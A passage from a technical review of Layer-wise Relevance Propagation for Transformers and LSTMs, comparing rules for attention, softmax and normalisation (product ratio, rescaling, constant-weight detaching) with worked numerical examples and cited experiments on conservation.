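|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 | 2.75 | 1.5 × 0.75/2.75 = 0.41 | 1.5 × 2/2.75 = 1.09 |
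| Token 2 | 0.25 × 4 = 1.0 | 4.25 | 1.0 × 0.25/4.25 = 0.06 | 1.0 × 4/4.25 = 0.94 |

The four shares add up to the output, 2.5, so conservation holds. The values together get 2.03, or 81%, and the attention weights get 0.47.

The values get more of the relevance only because they are larger numbers. Attention weights can't exceed 1, while values have no such limit. Because the weights must sum to 1, their average also shrinks as the text gets longer. In a text of 1,000 tokens the average is 0.001, and a weight of that size gets only 0.1% of the relevance when it multiplies a value of 1. The query–key path would then get almost none of the relevance, even though the output may depend heavily on which tokens the head attends to.

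### Negative factors and changes of scale

Both factors in the example head are positive. In a real model, values, queries and keys can all be negative, and the ratio then behaves badly.

| Factors | Product | Weight ratios |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2 | 6 | 0.6 and 0.4 |
| 6 and 1 | 6 | 0.86 and 0.14 |
| 3 and −2 | −6 | 3 and −2 |
| 2 and −1.9 | −3.8 | 20 and −19 |
| 2 and −2 | −4 | Division by zero |

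The linear rule also produces large ratios when terms cancel, but usually only for neurons whose output, and therefore relevance, is small. The product ratio divides by the sum of the factors, which can be close to zero even when the product is large. For example, factors of 2 and −1.9 have a sum of 0.1 and a product of −3.8. If this product enters the score with weight 1, its relevance is −3.8 and the messages are −76 and 72.2. These still add up to −3.8, so a conservation check would not detect the problem.

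In attention, division by zero occurs when a value is exactly the negative of its attention weight, such as a weight of 0.25 and a value of −0.25. Exact matches are unlikely, but a large model computes so many products that some will come close. Arras and colleagues add a small stabiliser to the denominator, as in the ε-rule. With factors of 2 and −2 and a stabiliser of 0.01, the ratios are finite, at 200 and −200, but they add up to 0. The two factors therefore receive very large scores of opposite sign, while the stabiliser absorbs all the relevance.

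Arras and colleagues also credit the proportional formula to *RUDDER* (2018), a reinforcement learning method that identifies which earlier steps led to a delayed reward. *RUDDER* notes that LRP has trouble when negative contributions cancel positive ones, so it uses a recurrent network with a positive activation function to make all contributions positive. This is possible when one designs the network to be explained, but not for a language model that someone else has already trained.

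The shares depend on the scale of the factors even when both are positive. In the table, doubling the factor 3 and halving the factor 2 leaves the product at 6 but raises the first factor's share from 60% to 86%. A change of units has the same effect. A car that travels at 60 km/h for 2 hours covers 120 km, and the speed's share of that distance is 97%. In kilometres per minute and minutes, the same journey is 1 × 120, and the speed's share is less than 1%.

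Neural networks have no fixed units either. Multiplying the matrix that produces a head's values by 10 and dividing the matrix applied to the head's output by 10 leaves the model's logits unchanged for every text. In the example head, the values become 20 and 40, the products keep their relevances of 1.5 and 1.0, and the attention weights' total share drops from 0.47 to 0.06. Two models with identical behaviour would therefore get different explanations. The linear rule gives both models the same explanation, because each of its terms includes the weight that compensates for the change. This seems to be the most serious objection to the product ratio, since it applies even when every number is positive and no denominator is small.

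### Is there a reason for the formula?

Neither paper justifies the product ratio. Ding and colleagues say they use it, and elsewhere describe their ratios as "carefully designed for the operators in NMT" (neural machine translation) without explaining the design. Voita and colleagues repeat the formula and cite the earlier paper.

The linear rule divides each term by the total, and those terms are actual parts of the neuron's value. The ratio has the same form, and its shares also add up to 1, but the factors do not add up to the product. When a network multiplies 3 by 2, it never adds them to get 5, so a share of 3/5 does not correspond to anything the network does.

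Many other formulas conserve relevance equally well. Arras and colleagues list three for a product of a gate and a signal:

- Divide in proportion to absolute values. This keeps the ratios between 0 and 1 but still depends on scale.
- Give each factor half, as in the equal-share rule. This depends on neither sign nor scale.
- Give everything to the signal and nothing to the gate. This doesn't depend on sign or scale either, but it requires a decision about which factor is the gate.

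They compared these rules and several other attribution methods on a task with a known right answer. They trained 50 tiny recurrent networks to add two numbers, some of them negative, placed at random positions in a sequence, so the relevance of each number should match the number itself. Four methods produced relevances that correlated perfectly with the two numbers and gave almost nothing to the rest of the sequence: gradient × input, deleting inputs one at a time, contextual decomposition, and LRP with all relevance going to the signal. The proportional ratio did not meet this standard. The networks had a single hidden unit and no attention, so the result is only suggestive for Transformers, but it gives little reason to trust the proportional ratio on harder problems.

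Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, looked for a theoretical reason in deep Taylor decomposition. They model the relevance of a gated product as a sigmoid (the gate) times a hyperbolic tangent (the signal) times a constant. A sigmoid never reaches zero, so every root lies where the signal is zero. At such a point, changing the gate has no effect on the product, so the first-order expansion assigns all the relevance to the signal. Their comparison of product rules lists the proportional ratio as not derivable from deep Taylor decomposition. This objection is weak on its own, given Sixt and Landgraf's criticism of that theory, but the objection that the ratio depends on scale does not rest on any theory of relevance.

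### What the papers leave unstated about attention

The product ratio might be tolerable if the two papers specified exactly where to apply it. Neither explains how relevance passes through the softmax, which is not a weighted sum, a product or a maximum. They also don't specify which formula applies to the attention-weighted sum, where both the weights and the values are computed. The formulas allow at least three treatments, which divide the example head's output differently.

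| Treatment of weight × value | To the attention weights | To the values | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product ratio for each product | 0.47 | 2.03 | 2.5 |
| Linear rule with the attention weights as fixed weights | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Linear rule applied to both factors | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |

Ding and colleagues write in their definitions that only source words influence the output of the attention layer, so the relevances of the source words must add up to the output's whole value. But in this kind of model the attention weights also depend on the target words already produced. If the weights received relevance, some of it would flow on to those target words. The definition therefore fits best with the second treatment, in which the weights receive no relevance and the product ratio is used only for the gates. This evidence is not conclusive, because Ding and colleagues may have overlooked the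 dependence.

Achtibat and colleagues reach a different conclusion. They write that "to the best of our knowledge" the 2017 method applies the linear rule to both factors, which would double the relevance at every attention layer. They also assume that it uses the identity rule for the softmax, passing each attention weight's relevance unchanged to its attention score, because it skips activation functions in general. In 2020, Voita and colleagues wrote in a footnote that neither the 2017 paper nor their own from 2019 describes any extension of the original LRP rules. They overlooked the product ratio, which is not among the original rules, but their statement is consistent with there being no special rule for the softmax.

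With the product ratio and the identity rule for the softmax, we can trace the example head's output back to the query and keys. The identity rule passes the relevances of the two attention weights, 0.41 and 0.06, unchanged to the attention scores, and the product ratio then divides each between the query and the corresponding key.

| Part of the head | Relevance |
|---|---|
| Query | 0.25 |
| Key 1 | 0.21 |
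| Key 2 | 0 |
| Value 1 | 1.09 |
| Value 2 | 0.94 |

The first key has positive relevance even though it lowers the head's output. Raising one attention weight always lowers the others, but the identity rule cannot capture this effect because it passes on each weight's relevance without accounting for the other tokens.

The identity rule can also make relevance explode. A real attention score is the sum of many products of query and key entries, and it can be zero or nearly zero when its attention weight is not. The identity rule still assigns relevance to such a score, and the linear rule then divides by the score. Achtibat and colleagues tested the identity rule for the softmax in Llama 2, with their own rules everywhere else, on a question about an article on Mount Everest. The relevances ranged from about −10¹⁵ to 10¹⁵, compared with −4 to 4 under their own softmax rule, and the heatmap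 looked like random noise.

Voita and colleagues also give no weight ratio for the Transformer's layer normalisation, and neither does the 2017 paper. They measure the relevance of attention heads in the encoder, which reads the source sentence. Relevance must pass from a logit back through the decoder to reach these heads. The decoder, which writes the translation, has its own attention and normalisation layers, so the missing rules affect every head they score.

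The released code does not show which rules produced the 2019 head scores. The instructions from Voita, Talbot and colleagues cover their experiments on removing heads but not the relevance calculation. The same repository contains an LRP version of the Transformer, but Voita, Sennrich and Titov, in *Analyzing Source and Target Contribution to NMT Predictions*, present it as the code for that later paper, which uses different rules. They also warn that the first version of the code contained an error. Anyone who wants to reproduce the 2019 scores from these materials has to choose rules for the softmax, the attention-weighted sum and layer normalisation without knowing whether they match the original ones.

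## Treating attention weights and values both as inputs

A Transformer computes both its attention weights and its values from each input text. Neither is a stored parameter like the weights of an ordinary neuron, so there is a good case for giving relevance to both. The keys also affect the output of the example head, and a method that sends all the relevance to the values omits this effect.

The linear rule can be applied with the attention weights as inputs and the values as fixed weights, or with the two roles swapped. Each application is correct on its own, but using both distributes the output's relevance score twice.

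### Why the total doubles

An attention head's output for all tokens is a matrix product:

$$O_{jp} = \sum_i A_{ji} V_{ip}$$

Here $O_{jp}$ is entry $p$ of the output for token $j$, $A_{ji}$ is the attention weight of token $j$ on token $i$, and $V_{ip}$ is entry $p$ of token $i$'s value vector. If $O_{jp}$ has relevance $R_{jp}$, the linear rule gives

$$R(A_{ji}) = \sum_p \frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{O_{jp}}\,R_{jp}, \qquad R(V_{ip}) = \sum_j \frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{O_{jp}}\,R_{jp}$$

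The attention weights together receive

$$\sum_{j,i} R(A_{ji}) = \sum_{j,p} \frac{\sum_i A_{ji}V_{ip}}{O_{jp}}\,R_{jp} = \sum_{j,p} R_{jp}$$

because the sum in the numerator is $O_{jp}$ itself. The same calculation for the values gives the same total, so the two factors together receive twice the relevance of the output. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) proved this in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*. Achtibat and colleagues showed that a small ε in the denominator makes almost no difference and that the z+ rule has the same problem.

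| | Relevance of the attention weight | Relevance of the value |
|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Token 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Total | 2.5 | 2.5 |

In the example head, an output of 2.5 becomes a total relevance of 5. Each score is the amount the output falls when that input is set to zero and the others are left unchanged. For example, zeroing either the first value or the first attention weight lowers the output by 1.5. Zeroing either factor removes their whole product, so the two effects add up to twice the product.

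Rescaling all the relevance scores at the end can't correct this doubling, because different paths pass through different numbers of products. Attention scores are also products, of queries and keys, so the relevance that reaches them doubles again, while relevance that takes the residual connection around the attention block doesn't double. Suppose a layer has a relevance of 10, half of which goes through the attention block and half around it. After one doubling, the attention path has 10 and the residual path has 5. Dividing both by 1.5 restores the total but leaves two thirds of it on the attention path instead of half.

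### Positive shares and a Taylor expansion

Voita and colleagues extended LRP to the Transformer in their 2020 paper on source and target contributions. They wanted to know what fraction of each translation decision comes from the source sentence and what fraction from the words already translated. For linear layers they use the αβ-rule with α = 1 and β = 0, which keeps every share positive:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}^+}{z_j^+}\,R_j, \qquad z_j^+ = \sum_i z_{ij}^+ + b_j^+$$

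This is the z+ rule, with positive biases included in the denominator. They had also tried giving positive and negative terms equal weight, but rejected this because the heatmaps did not show reasonable patterns.

The softmax has no terms $z_{ij}$ of its own, so they construct some with a first-order Taylor expansion. For a function $f_j$ with $n$ inputs, and with the zero vector as the reference point, the terms are

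$$z_{ij} = \frac{1}{n}f_j(0) + \frac{\partial f_j}{\partial x_i}(x)\,x_i$$

The first part spreads the function's output at zero, which belongs to no input, evenly over all the inputs. The second part is gradient × input. The terms then go into the αβ-rule as if they came from a weighted sum. Voita and colleagues use this formula for the softmax, layer normalisation and residual connections. It changes nothing for a residual connection, because the output at zero is 0 and the terms are the two numbers being added.

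The softmax outputs $1/n$ at zero because equal scores give equal weights. With two tokens, each score therefore starts with a term of 0.25. In the example head, the derivative of each attention weight is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875 with respect to its own score and −0.1875 with respect to the other.

| | Score 1 (ln 3) | Score 2 (0) |
|---|---|---|
| Terms for attention weight 1 | 0.25 + 0.206 = 0.456 | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 |
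| Terms for attention weight 2 | 0.25 − 0.206 = 0.044 | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 |
| Share of weight 1's relevance | 65% | 35% |
| Share of weight 2's relevance | 15% | 85% |

The terms for the first weight add up to 0.706 instead of 0.75 because the expansion is only approximate. The αβ-rule still conserves relevance because it divides by the sum of the terms. If the two attention weights have relevances of 1.5 and 1.0, the scores receive 1.12 and 1.38, and the larger amount goes to a score that is zero.

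The z+ rule also suits Transformers less well than the image classifiers researchers first used it on. In a rectifying network, neurons with negative sums get no relevance, but the sums in a Transformer's residual connections can be negative and still matter. If a block adds 2 to an entry of −3, the result is −1, and the z+ rule gives all the relevance to the 2, even though the 2 made the result less negative.

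It is also unclear whether this scheme avoids the doubling. Voita and colleagues describe the attention operations other than the softmax as linear functions and apply the αβ-rule to them. That description is accurate only if one factor of each product is fixed, and they don't specify which. Achtibat and colleagues assume that both factors receive relevance and conclude that the method breaks conservation. Voita and colleagues expect total relevance to be conserved across all source and target tokens together. It is not conserved within the decoder alone, because some relevance passes to the encoder at every layer. They define the source and target contributions to sum to 1. If Achtibat and colleagues are right, reaching that sum requires an extra normalisation, and the fractions could still be wrong for the reason given above.

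### Rescaling the two totals

Chefer and colleagues accept the doubling and then correct it on the spot. They start from a relevance of 1 for the class they want to explain, instead of its logit, so every relevance is a fraction of the whole. Whenever a layer combines two computed quantities $u$ and $v$, they apply the plain linear rule to both. Write $S_u$ and $S_v$ for the resulting totals and $R$ for the total relevance of the layer's output. They then rescale each score of $u$:

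$$\bar{R}^u_j = R^u_j \cdot \frac{|S_u|}{|S_u| + |S_v|} \cdot \frac{R}{S_u}$$

The formula for $v$ is the same with $u$ and $v$ swapped. The last fraction alone would scale $u$'s total to $R$, and the middle fraction reduces it to $u$'s portion. Chefer and colleagues prove in a second lemma that the new totals are non-negative and add up to $R$.

In a matrix product, the formula splits relevance equally between the two factors, because the doubling proof shows that $S_u$ and $S_v$ both equal $R$. The middle fraction is then 1/2 and the last is 1, so the rescaling halves every score. In the example head, the attention weights get 0.75 and 0.5, and so do the values.

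Code based on the method confirms this. A BERT version on Hugging Face applies the plain rule to each matrix product and divides both results by 2. The database company Zilliz (2022) adapted the original layer code and implements the full formula only for additions.

Halving gives the same scores, apart from the effect of ε, as the equal-share rule that Achtibat and colleagues later derived from deep Taylor decomposition. They object that the normalisation of Chefer and colleagues does not conform to that theory. Since the scores match for matrix products, the objection there can only concern the justification.

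Halving restores conservation, but it makes the shares depend on how a network groups its multiplications. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the network multiplies the first two numbers first, the shares are 6, 6 and 12, and if it multiplies the last two first, they are 12, 6 and 6. Without halving, every factor would get 24 under either grouping, which is also how much the product falls when any factor becomes zero. In ordinary attention the softmax fixes the order, since the model has to multiply queries and keys before it can use the values. The ambiguity matters more in practice for attention variants without a softmax.

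For residual connections, the rescaling formula does more than halve the relevance. Chefer and colleagues worry that when a block's output almost cancels a large entry, the two will receive huge shares of opposite sign. The table shows the effect for a single entry with a relevance of 1.

| Input and block output | Linear rule | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.75 and 0.25 |
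| 3 and −2 | 3 and −2 | 0.6 and 0.4 |
| 1,000 and −999 | 1,000 and −999 | 0.5003 and 0.4997 |

If both totals are positive, the formula leaves them unchanged. If one is negative, the formula flips its sign and shrinks both. For a single entry, this means sharing relevance in proportion to absolute size. Bach and colleagues used that scheme to show that a way of dividing relevance can conserve the score without being sensible. The block in the second row receives positive relevance even though it lowered the entry by 2.

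The formula can also leave large scores in place, because it limits only the totals over all tokens and entries. Suppose a vector has entries 1,000 and −999, and the block adds −999 and 1,000, giving 1 and 1. If each resulting entry has a relevance of 1, the input's shares are 1,000 and −999, and the block's are −999 and 1,000. Each pair totals 1. Because both totals are positive, the rescaling leaves these large scores unchanged.

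### Zero scores and exploding relevance

Both schemes can give relevance to an attention score of zero. Chefer and colleagues' code uses the identity rule for the softmax, and Voita and colleagues give every score a share of the softmax's output at zero. The linear rule then divides by the score. Achtibat and colleagues trace the resulting instability to the softmax giving a positive weight to a score of zero. A function that is zero at zero doesn't cause this problem, because an output of zero gets no relevance.

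The example head's second score is zero but has a relevance of 0.5 under Chefer and colleagues' rules. Zilliz's version of the code returns 0 whenever a denominator is exactly zero, so this relevance is lost.

| Part of the head | Relevance with halved products and the identity rule |
|---|---|
| Query | 0.375 |
| Key 1 | 0.375 |
| Key 2 | 0 |
| Value 1 | 0.75 |
| Value 2 | 0.5 |
| Lost at the zero score | 0.5 |

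A score near zero does more harm. If the score is the sum of two products, 2 and −1.99, a relevance of 0.5 is redistributed as messages of 100 and −99.5. Earlier layers split these messages further and may amplify them again.

A score of zero has no special meaning, either. Adding 1 to both keys in the example head raises both scores by 1, which removes the division by zero but leaves the attention weights and the output unchanged. So whether these rules break down depends partly on an offset that doesn't affect the model's output.

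In Achtibat and colleagues' Llama 2 test, spreading the bias term evenly did as badly as the identity rule, with relevances again reaching about 10¹⁵. The scores stayed between −4 and 4 both under their own softmax rule and when the attention weights were treated as constants. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 has 32 layers, so growth of about threefold per layer would be enough to reach 10¹⁵. At that size, conservation also fails numerically, because the computations used a 16-bit format in which neighbouring numbers near 10¹⁵ are about 4 trillion apart, and a logit of ordinary size is lost in the rounding.

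This is strong evidence against these softmax rules when the ordinary linear rule comes next, but weaker evidence against Voita and colleagues' full method, because the test changed only the softmax rule. Their full method also uses the z+ rule, under which shares always lie between 0 and 1. With products of 2 and −1.99, the z+ rule sends all the relevance to the first product, so the relevance doesn't explode. Achtibat and colleagues say they left both earlier methods out of their benchmark because of instabilities in preliminary experiments, but their published example tests neither method in full. The example is closer to Chefer and colleagues' method, which uses the ordinary linear rule for queries and keys.

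One could also leave out the bias and divide by the sum of the gradient × input terms. Achtibat and colleagues warn that this can reverse signs. In the example head, the terms for the second attention weight are −0.206 and 0. Dividing each by their sum gives 1 and 0, so the first score receives all of that weight's relevance with a positive sign, even though raising the first score lowers the second weight.

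### From relevance to a combined map

Chefer and colleagues do not use the propagated relevance as their explanation. They read off the relevance of the attention weights in each block $b$, multiply it by the gradient of the class score with respect to those weights, keep the positive results and average them over the heads:

$$\bar{A}^{(b)} = I + \mathbb{E}_h\left(\nabla A^{(b)} \odot R^{(b)}\right)^+$$

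The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and the identity matrix $I$ represents the residual connection. Multiplying the matrices of all the blocks gives a matrix of links between tokens. The explanation is the row for the special token used for classification. The method adapts attention rollout, an older technique that multiplies the attention weights themselves and so gives the same map for every class.

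They added gradients because, in their tests on image classifiers, the LRP variants produced nearly the same heatmap for every class. Sixt and Landgraf later found much the same for the z+ rule. The gradient differs between classes, so including it makes the heatmap differ too.

The result is a non-negative score for how strongly attention links each input token to the classifier's answer, with extra weight where the class score is sensitive to the attention. It is not a share of the class score. The table shows the calculation for the example head, with a starting relevance of 1, and for a variant whose second value is −4. The gradient with respect to an attention weight is the value that weight multiplies.

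| | Contribution to output | Relevance of attention weight | Gradient | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Token 2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Token 1, variant | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Token 2, variant | −1.0 | −1.0 | −4 | 4 |

In the original head, the token that contributes less gets the higher score. In the variant, the token that lowers the output gets the highest score of all, because a negative relevance times a negative gradient is positive. (In a full model, the positive-only rule in the linear layers can give relevance and gradient different signs, and the map then discards the product.)

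Achtibat and colleagues say that the map approximates a mean squared relevance. Relevance under the linear rule already resembles an attention weight times its gradient, so multiplying by the gradient again counts the gradient twice. The map's scores don't add up to the output and can't be negative, so they are no longer relevance in the additive sense. The map also has no scores for neurons outside the attention weights.

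Chefer and colleagues would probably not be troubled by this, since they call their approach "mechanistic" and their stated goal is better performance on accepted benchmarks rather than a theory of relevance. On one benchmark, which compares heatmaps with the outlines of objects in photographs, the full map classified 79.7% of pixels correctly, against 51.1% for ordinary LRP. Using only the block nearest the output gave 78.3%, while using only a block near the input gave 60.3%. That drop may mean that relevance deteriorates as it is propagated towards the input, although early blocks could simply contain less information about the class.

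Their experiments omit a map with gradients and attention weights but no relevance, which would show what LRP adds. The same group tried this in a follow-up. According to Achtibat and colleagues, dropping the relevance made the explanations more faithful in cross-attention layers, where one sequence attends to another.

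## Holding attention weights and normalisation constant

Ali and colleagues avoid the doubling by assigning no relevance to the attention weights. When explaining an output, they treat every attention weight and normalisation divisor as a constant. This reduces attention and normalisation to weighted sums, so the linear rule can divide relevance among their inputs. This constant-weight rule, which later papers call CP-LRP, came from an analysis of how gradient × input fails in Transformers.

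### Why gradient × input does not add up

Under gradient × input, the total relevance of a layer's inputs is $\sum_i x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$, the rate at which the score $f$ changes when all the inputs grow by the same proportion. If doubling a layer's inputs doubles its outputs, as in a weighted sum without a bias, the inputs and outputs have the same total relevance. Attention and normalisation don't scale this way.

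In an attention head, larger values give a proportionally larger output, so the value path conserves relevance. Larger keys or queries, however, push the attention scores further apart and change the attention weights. The first proposition of Ali and colleagues (3.1 in their paper) measures the resulting error. For a single output number $O = \sum_i a_i v_i$ with attention scores $s_i$, it comes to

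$$\text{total relevance of the inputs} = R(O) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(s, v)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial O}, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(s,v) = \sum_i a_i s_i v_i - \Big(\sum_i a_i s_i\Big)\Big(\sum_i a_i v_i\Big)$$

The covariance is positive if tokens with higher scores tend to have larger values. It appears twice, once from the keys and once from the queries. The paper states the proposition for scores and values that average zero, but this assumption seems unnecessary because both extra terms in the general equation in its appendix are covariances.

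In the example head, the token with the higher score has the smaller value, so the covariance is negative (−0.41). The inputs together get 2.5 − 0.82 = 1.68 instead of 2.5. Ali and colleagues expect such errors to be common, because a head computes its scores from the same tokens that supply its values. Some heads then get too much relevance and others too little.

Normalisation is a more extreme case. Write $\tilde{x}_i$ for an entry after subtracting the mean and $V$ for the variance. Leaving out the learned scale and shift, layer normalisation computes

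$$y_i = \frac{\tilde{x}_i}{\sqrt{\varepsilon + V}}$$

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. To find the total relevance of the inputs, multiply them all by a factor $t$. The numerator becomes $t\tilde{x}_i$ and the variance becomes $t^2V$. The rate of change at $t = 1$ is

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\frac{t\,\tilde{x}_i}{\sqrt{\varepsilon + t^2V}}\,\Bigg|_{t=1} = \frac{\tilde{x}_i}{\sqrt{\varepsilon + V}} - \frac{V\,\tilde{x}_i}{(\varepsilon + V)^{3/2}} = \frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon + V}\,y_i$$

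Multiplying by $\partial f/\partial y_i$ and summing over the outputs gives the second proposition (3.2):

$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon + V}\sum_i R(y_i)$$

With ε = 10⁻⁶ and a variance of 1, about one millionth of the relevance remains, because normalisation removes differences of scale. For example, doubling every entry of a vector barely changes the normalised result.

The individual relevance scores can be nonzero, but they must sum to zero. The same derivation holds for RMSNorm, with the mean square in place of the variance. For example, if the entries are 1 and 7, their root mean square is 5, so the outputs are 0.2 and 1.4. To explain the second output, gradient × input assigns −0.028 to the first entry and 0.028 to the second, even though that output is the second entry divided by 5 and would be zero if the entry were zero.

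BERT normalises after each residual addition, so all relevance must pass through the normalisation layers. In models that normalise just before each block, the residual connections carry some of the relevance around the normalisation, but relevance that goes through a block must still pass through it.

### The two rules

For attention, Ali and colleagues apply the linear rule with the attention weights in the role of learned weights:

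$$R(V_{ip}) = \sum_j \frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{\sum_k A_{jk}V_{kp}}\,R(O_{jp}), \qquad R(A_{ji}) = 0$$

The first formula is the half of Chefer and colleagues' initial double application that assigns relevance to the values. The attention weights get no relevance, so none passes through the softmax to the queries and keys.

For layer normalisation, a fixed divisor leaves only the subtraction of the mean, which is a weighted sum. With $N$ entries and $\delta_{ij}$ equal to 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise, the rule is

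$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i\,(\delta_{ij} - \frac{1}{N})}{\sum_k x_k\,(\delta_{kj} - \frac{1}{N})}\,R(y_j)$$

The divisor appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. (The paper describes $N$ as the number of tokens, but layer normalisation in a Transformer averages over the entries of one token's vector. The algebra is the same either way.) RMSNorm subtracts no mean, so each entry keeps the relevance of the corresponding output. In the example with entries 1 and 7, the second entry gets the whole 1.4.

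Subtracting the mean makes the relevance shares depend on an arbitrary offset again. For a vector with entries 5, 2 and −1, the first output's relevance goes to them in shares of 1.11, −0.22 and 0.11. Adding 10 to every entry leaves the normalised vector unchanged, but the shares become 3.33, −1.33 and −1. This matters little when the mean is small compared with the entries that carry the relevance.

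Holding the divisor constant also ignores how one entry can reduce another's output. With the entries in the other order, 7 and 1, the second output is 0.2, and setting the 7 to zero would raise it to 1.41. The rule assigns the 7 no relevance for this output, even though the 7 reduced it. In a vector with thousands of entries, a single entry usually has much less influence on the divisor, so the approximation is more reasonable for normalisation than for attention, where a few scores can determine nearly all the weights.

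Achtibat and colleagues reject constant attention weights but agree with holding the normalisation divisor constant. They work within deep Taylor decomposition and accept a decomposition without a bias term for operations such as RMSNorm, whose output is zero when its input is zero. In a first-order expansion of RMSNorm around the zero vector, the divisor is √ε and its slope is zero, so each output depends only on the corresponding input entry. That entry gets all the output's relevance, as it does with a fixed divisor.

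### Computing relevance by detaching

Neither rule needs a program that passes relevance from layer to layer. Software such as PyTorch computes gradients by recording each operation and then working backward through the record. Its `detach()` function returns the same number without the record of where it came from, so the gradient computation treats the number as a constant. Ali and colleagues detach the attention weights and the normalisation divisors, leave the rest of the model alone and run ordinary gradient × input:

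$$O_{jp} = \sum_i [A_{ji}]_{\text{detach}}\,V_{ip}, \qquad y_i = \frac{x_i - \text{mean}(x)}{\big[\sqrt{\varepsilon + V}\,\big]_{\text{detach}}}$$

The model's predictions stay the same, and only the gradients change. To see why this gives the right shares, take a product $av$ with a detached weight $a$, and let $g$ be the derivative of the score with respect to the product. The derivative with respect to $v$ is then $ag$, and multiplying by $v$ gives $avg$, which is the relevance of the whole product. The weight has no gradient, so it gets zero relevance.

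*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) proves this equivalence for each type of layer. It also notes that detaching has a numerical advantage because it avoids the division in the linear rule. There is then no need to choose an ε, and no relevance is lost to it.

The same proofs cover activation functions. Replacing $g(z)$ by $z\,[g(z)/z]_{\text{detach}}$ leaves the output unchanged and passes all the relevance through, as the identity rule requires. Arras, Puri and colleagues say that early implementations, including that of Ali and colleagues, lacked this step and used LRP rules only inside the attention blocks. They credit a 2023 paper with the first implementation for a complete Transformer.

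Detaching also saves computation because the software has fewer gradients to compute. On sentences from film reviews, Ali and colleagues needed an average of 12 milliseconds per explanation, compared with 17 for plain gradient × input. *HiLRP* (2026), a method for vision Transformers, still detaches the attention weights and normalisation divisors, and uses the γ-rule for linear and convolutional layers. Its algorithm aborts if any normalisation layer runs without the modification. This check is sensible because a single unmodified layer can destroy nearly all the relevance that passes through it without causing an error message.

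### Does the total come out right?

Ali and colleagues tested conservation on two trained models. One classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The other, a two-layer Graphormer (a Transformer for graphs), recognised handwritten digits from connected image patches. For each example, they plotted the model's output score against the total relevance of its inputs. If conservation held perfectly, every point would lie on the diagonal.

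With both rules, the points lay much closer to the diagonal than with gradient × input. On the digits, the total relevance from gradient × input was almost anticorrelated with the score, so reading its relevance values as shares of the score would have been badly misleading.

Small deviations remained, which the paper attributes to biases in the linear layers. The activation functions may also have contributed, given what the early implementation left out. Arras, Puri and colleagues suggest checking whether biases are the cause by setting them all to zero. The relevances should then add up exactly to the logit, and if they do not, the code contains an error.

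The plots confirm that the implementation works and that the losses described by the two propositions are large in trained models. They can't show that the shares are correct, since the rules conserve relevance by design. An appendix reports that attention rollout and two other attention-based methods don't conserve the score either, but they weren't designed to.

### The precedent in recurrent networks

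Ali and colleagues took the idea of holding attention weights constant from work on LSTMs, which are recurrent networks with gates. In *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (2017), Arras, Montavon and colleagues had to divide relevance between a gate and the signal it multiplies, and they gave all of it to the signal.

They reasoned that the gate has already had its effect by the time relevance is propagated back. Suppose a gate of 0.1 multiplies a signal of 5, and the product enters the score with weight 1. The signal then receives all of the product's relevance, 0.5. If the gate had been fully open, the signal would have received 5. The gate's value therefore affects how much relevance the signal receives, even though the gate receives none.

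The resulting explanations could still reflect context. For the class "very negative", "n't" before "waste" and "not" before "horrible" had negative relevance, but such words had positive relevance before "worth", "funny" or "good".

In *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) described the same rule differently, by treating the gates as weights that change at every time step. A vector of gates is then a diagonal weight matrix. An attention weight fits both descriptions because it lies between 0 and 1 and scales a vector that carries the content.

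Tuckey, Broda and Russo (2019), in *Saliency Maps Generation for Automatic Text Summarization*, had already used the gate rule for attention, in an LSTM model that summarised news articles. They produced a relevance map of the article for each of the first 50 words of a summary. The maps for any one article were nearly identical and did not correlate with the attention weights. Cutting off the relevance through the attention mechanism changed the maps little, so Tuckey and colleagues suspected that most of the information reached the summariser without passing through attention. Deleting the words with the most relevance damaged some summaries quickly but made little difference to others. The model's summaries were poor even before any words were deleted, so it is hard to attribute these results to the rule.

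Deep Taylor decomposition supports the gate rule only approximately in an LSTM, because the signal passes through a hyperbolic tangent that flattens out for large inputs. Arras and colleagues note in their 2019 chapter on LSTMs that the decomposition is exact without that flattening. Attention seems to fit the exact case, because a softmax weight, like a sigmoid gate, is never zero, and the value enters the product directly. But the argument still has the weaknesses of deep Taylor decomposition, including its dependence on the choice of root.

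In one of that chapter's experiments, networks had to subtract the second of two positive numbers in a sequence from the first. The first number's relevance should therefore rise as that number increases, and the second number's relevance should fall as that number increases. Only the gate rule and gradient × input produced this pattern. But the gate rule's results got worse in networks with more memory cells, perhaps because those networks also used their gates to store the numbers. Whether gates only control information, as the rule assumes, or also carry it depends on what the network has learned.

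### What the rule leaves out

A second experiment in the chapter shows that ignoring gates can miss a relevant input. In a game, an agent moves along a line and collects coins, which earn a reward only after it has picked up a moneybag. An LSTM learned to predict the final reward by using the moneybag to open a gate that let it count coins. The gate rule gave relevance to the coins and none to the moneybag, while the product ratio and the equal-share rule both gave relevance to the moneybag.

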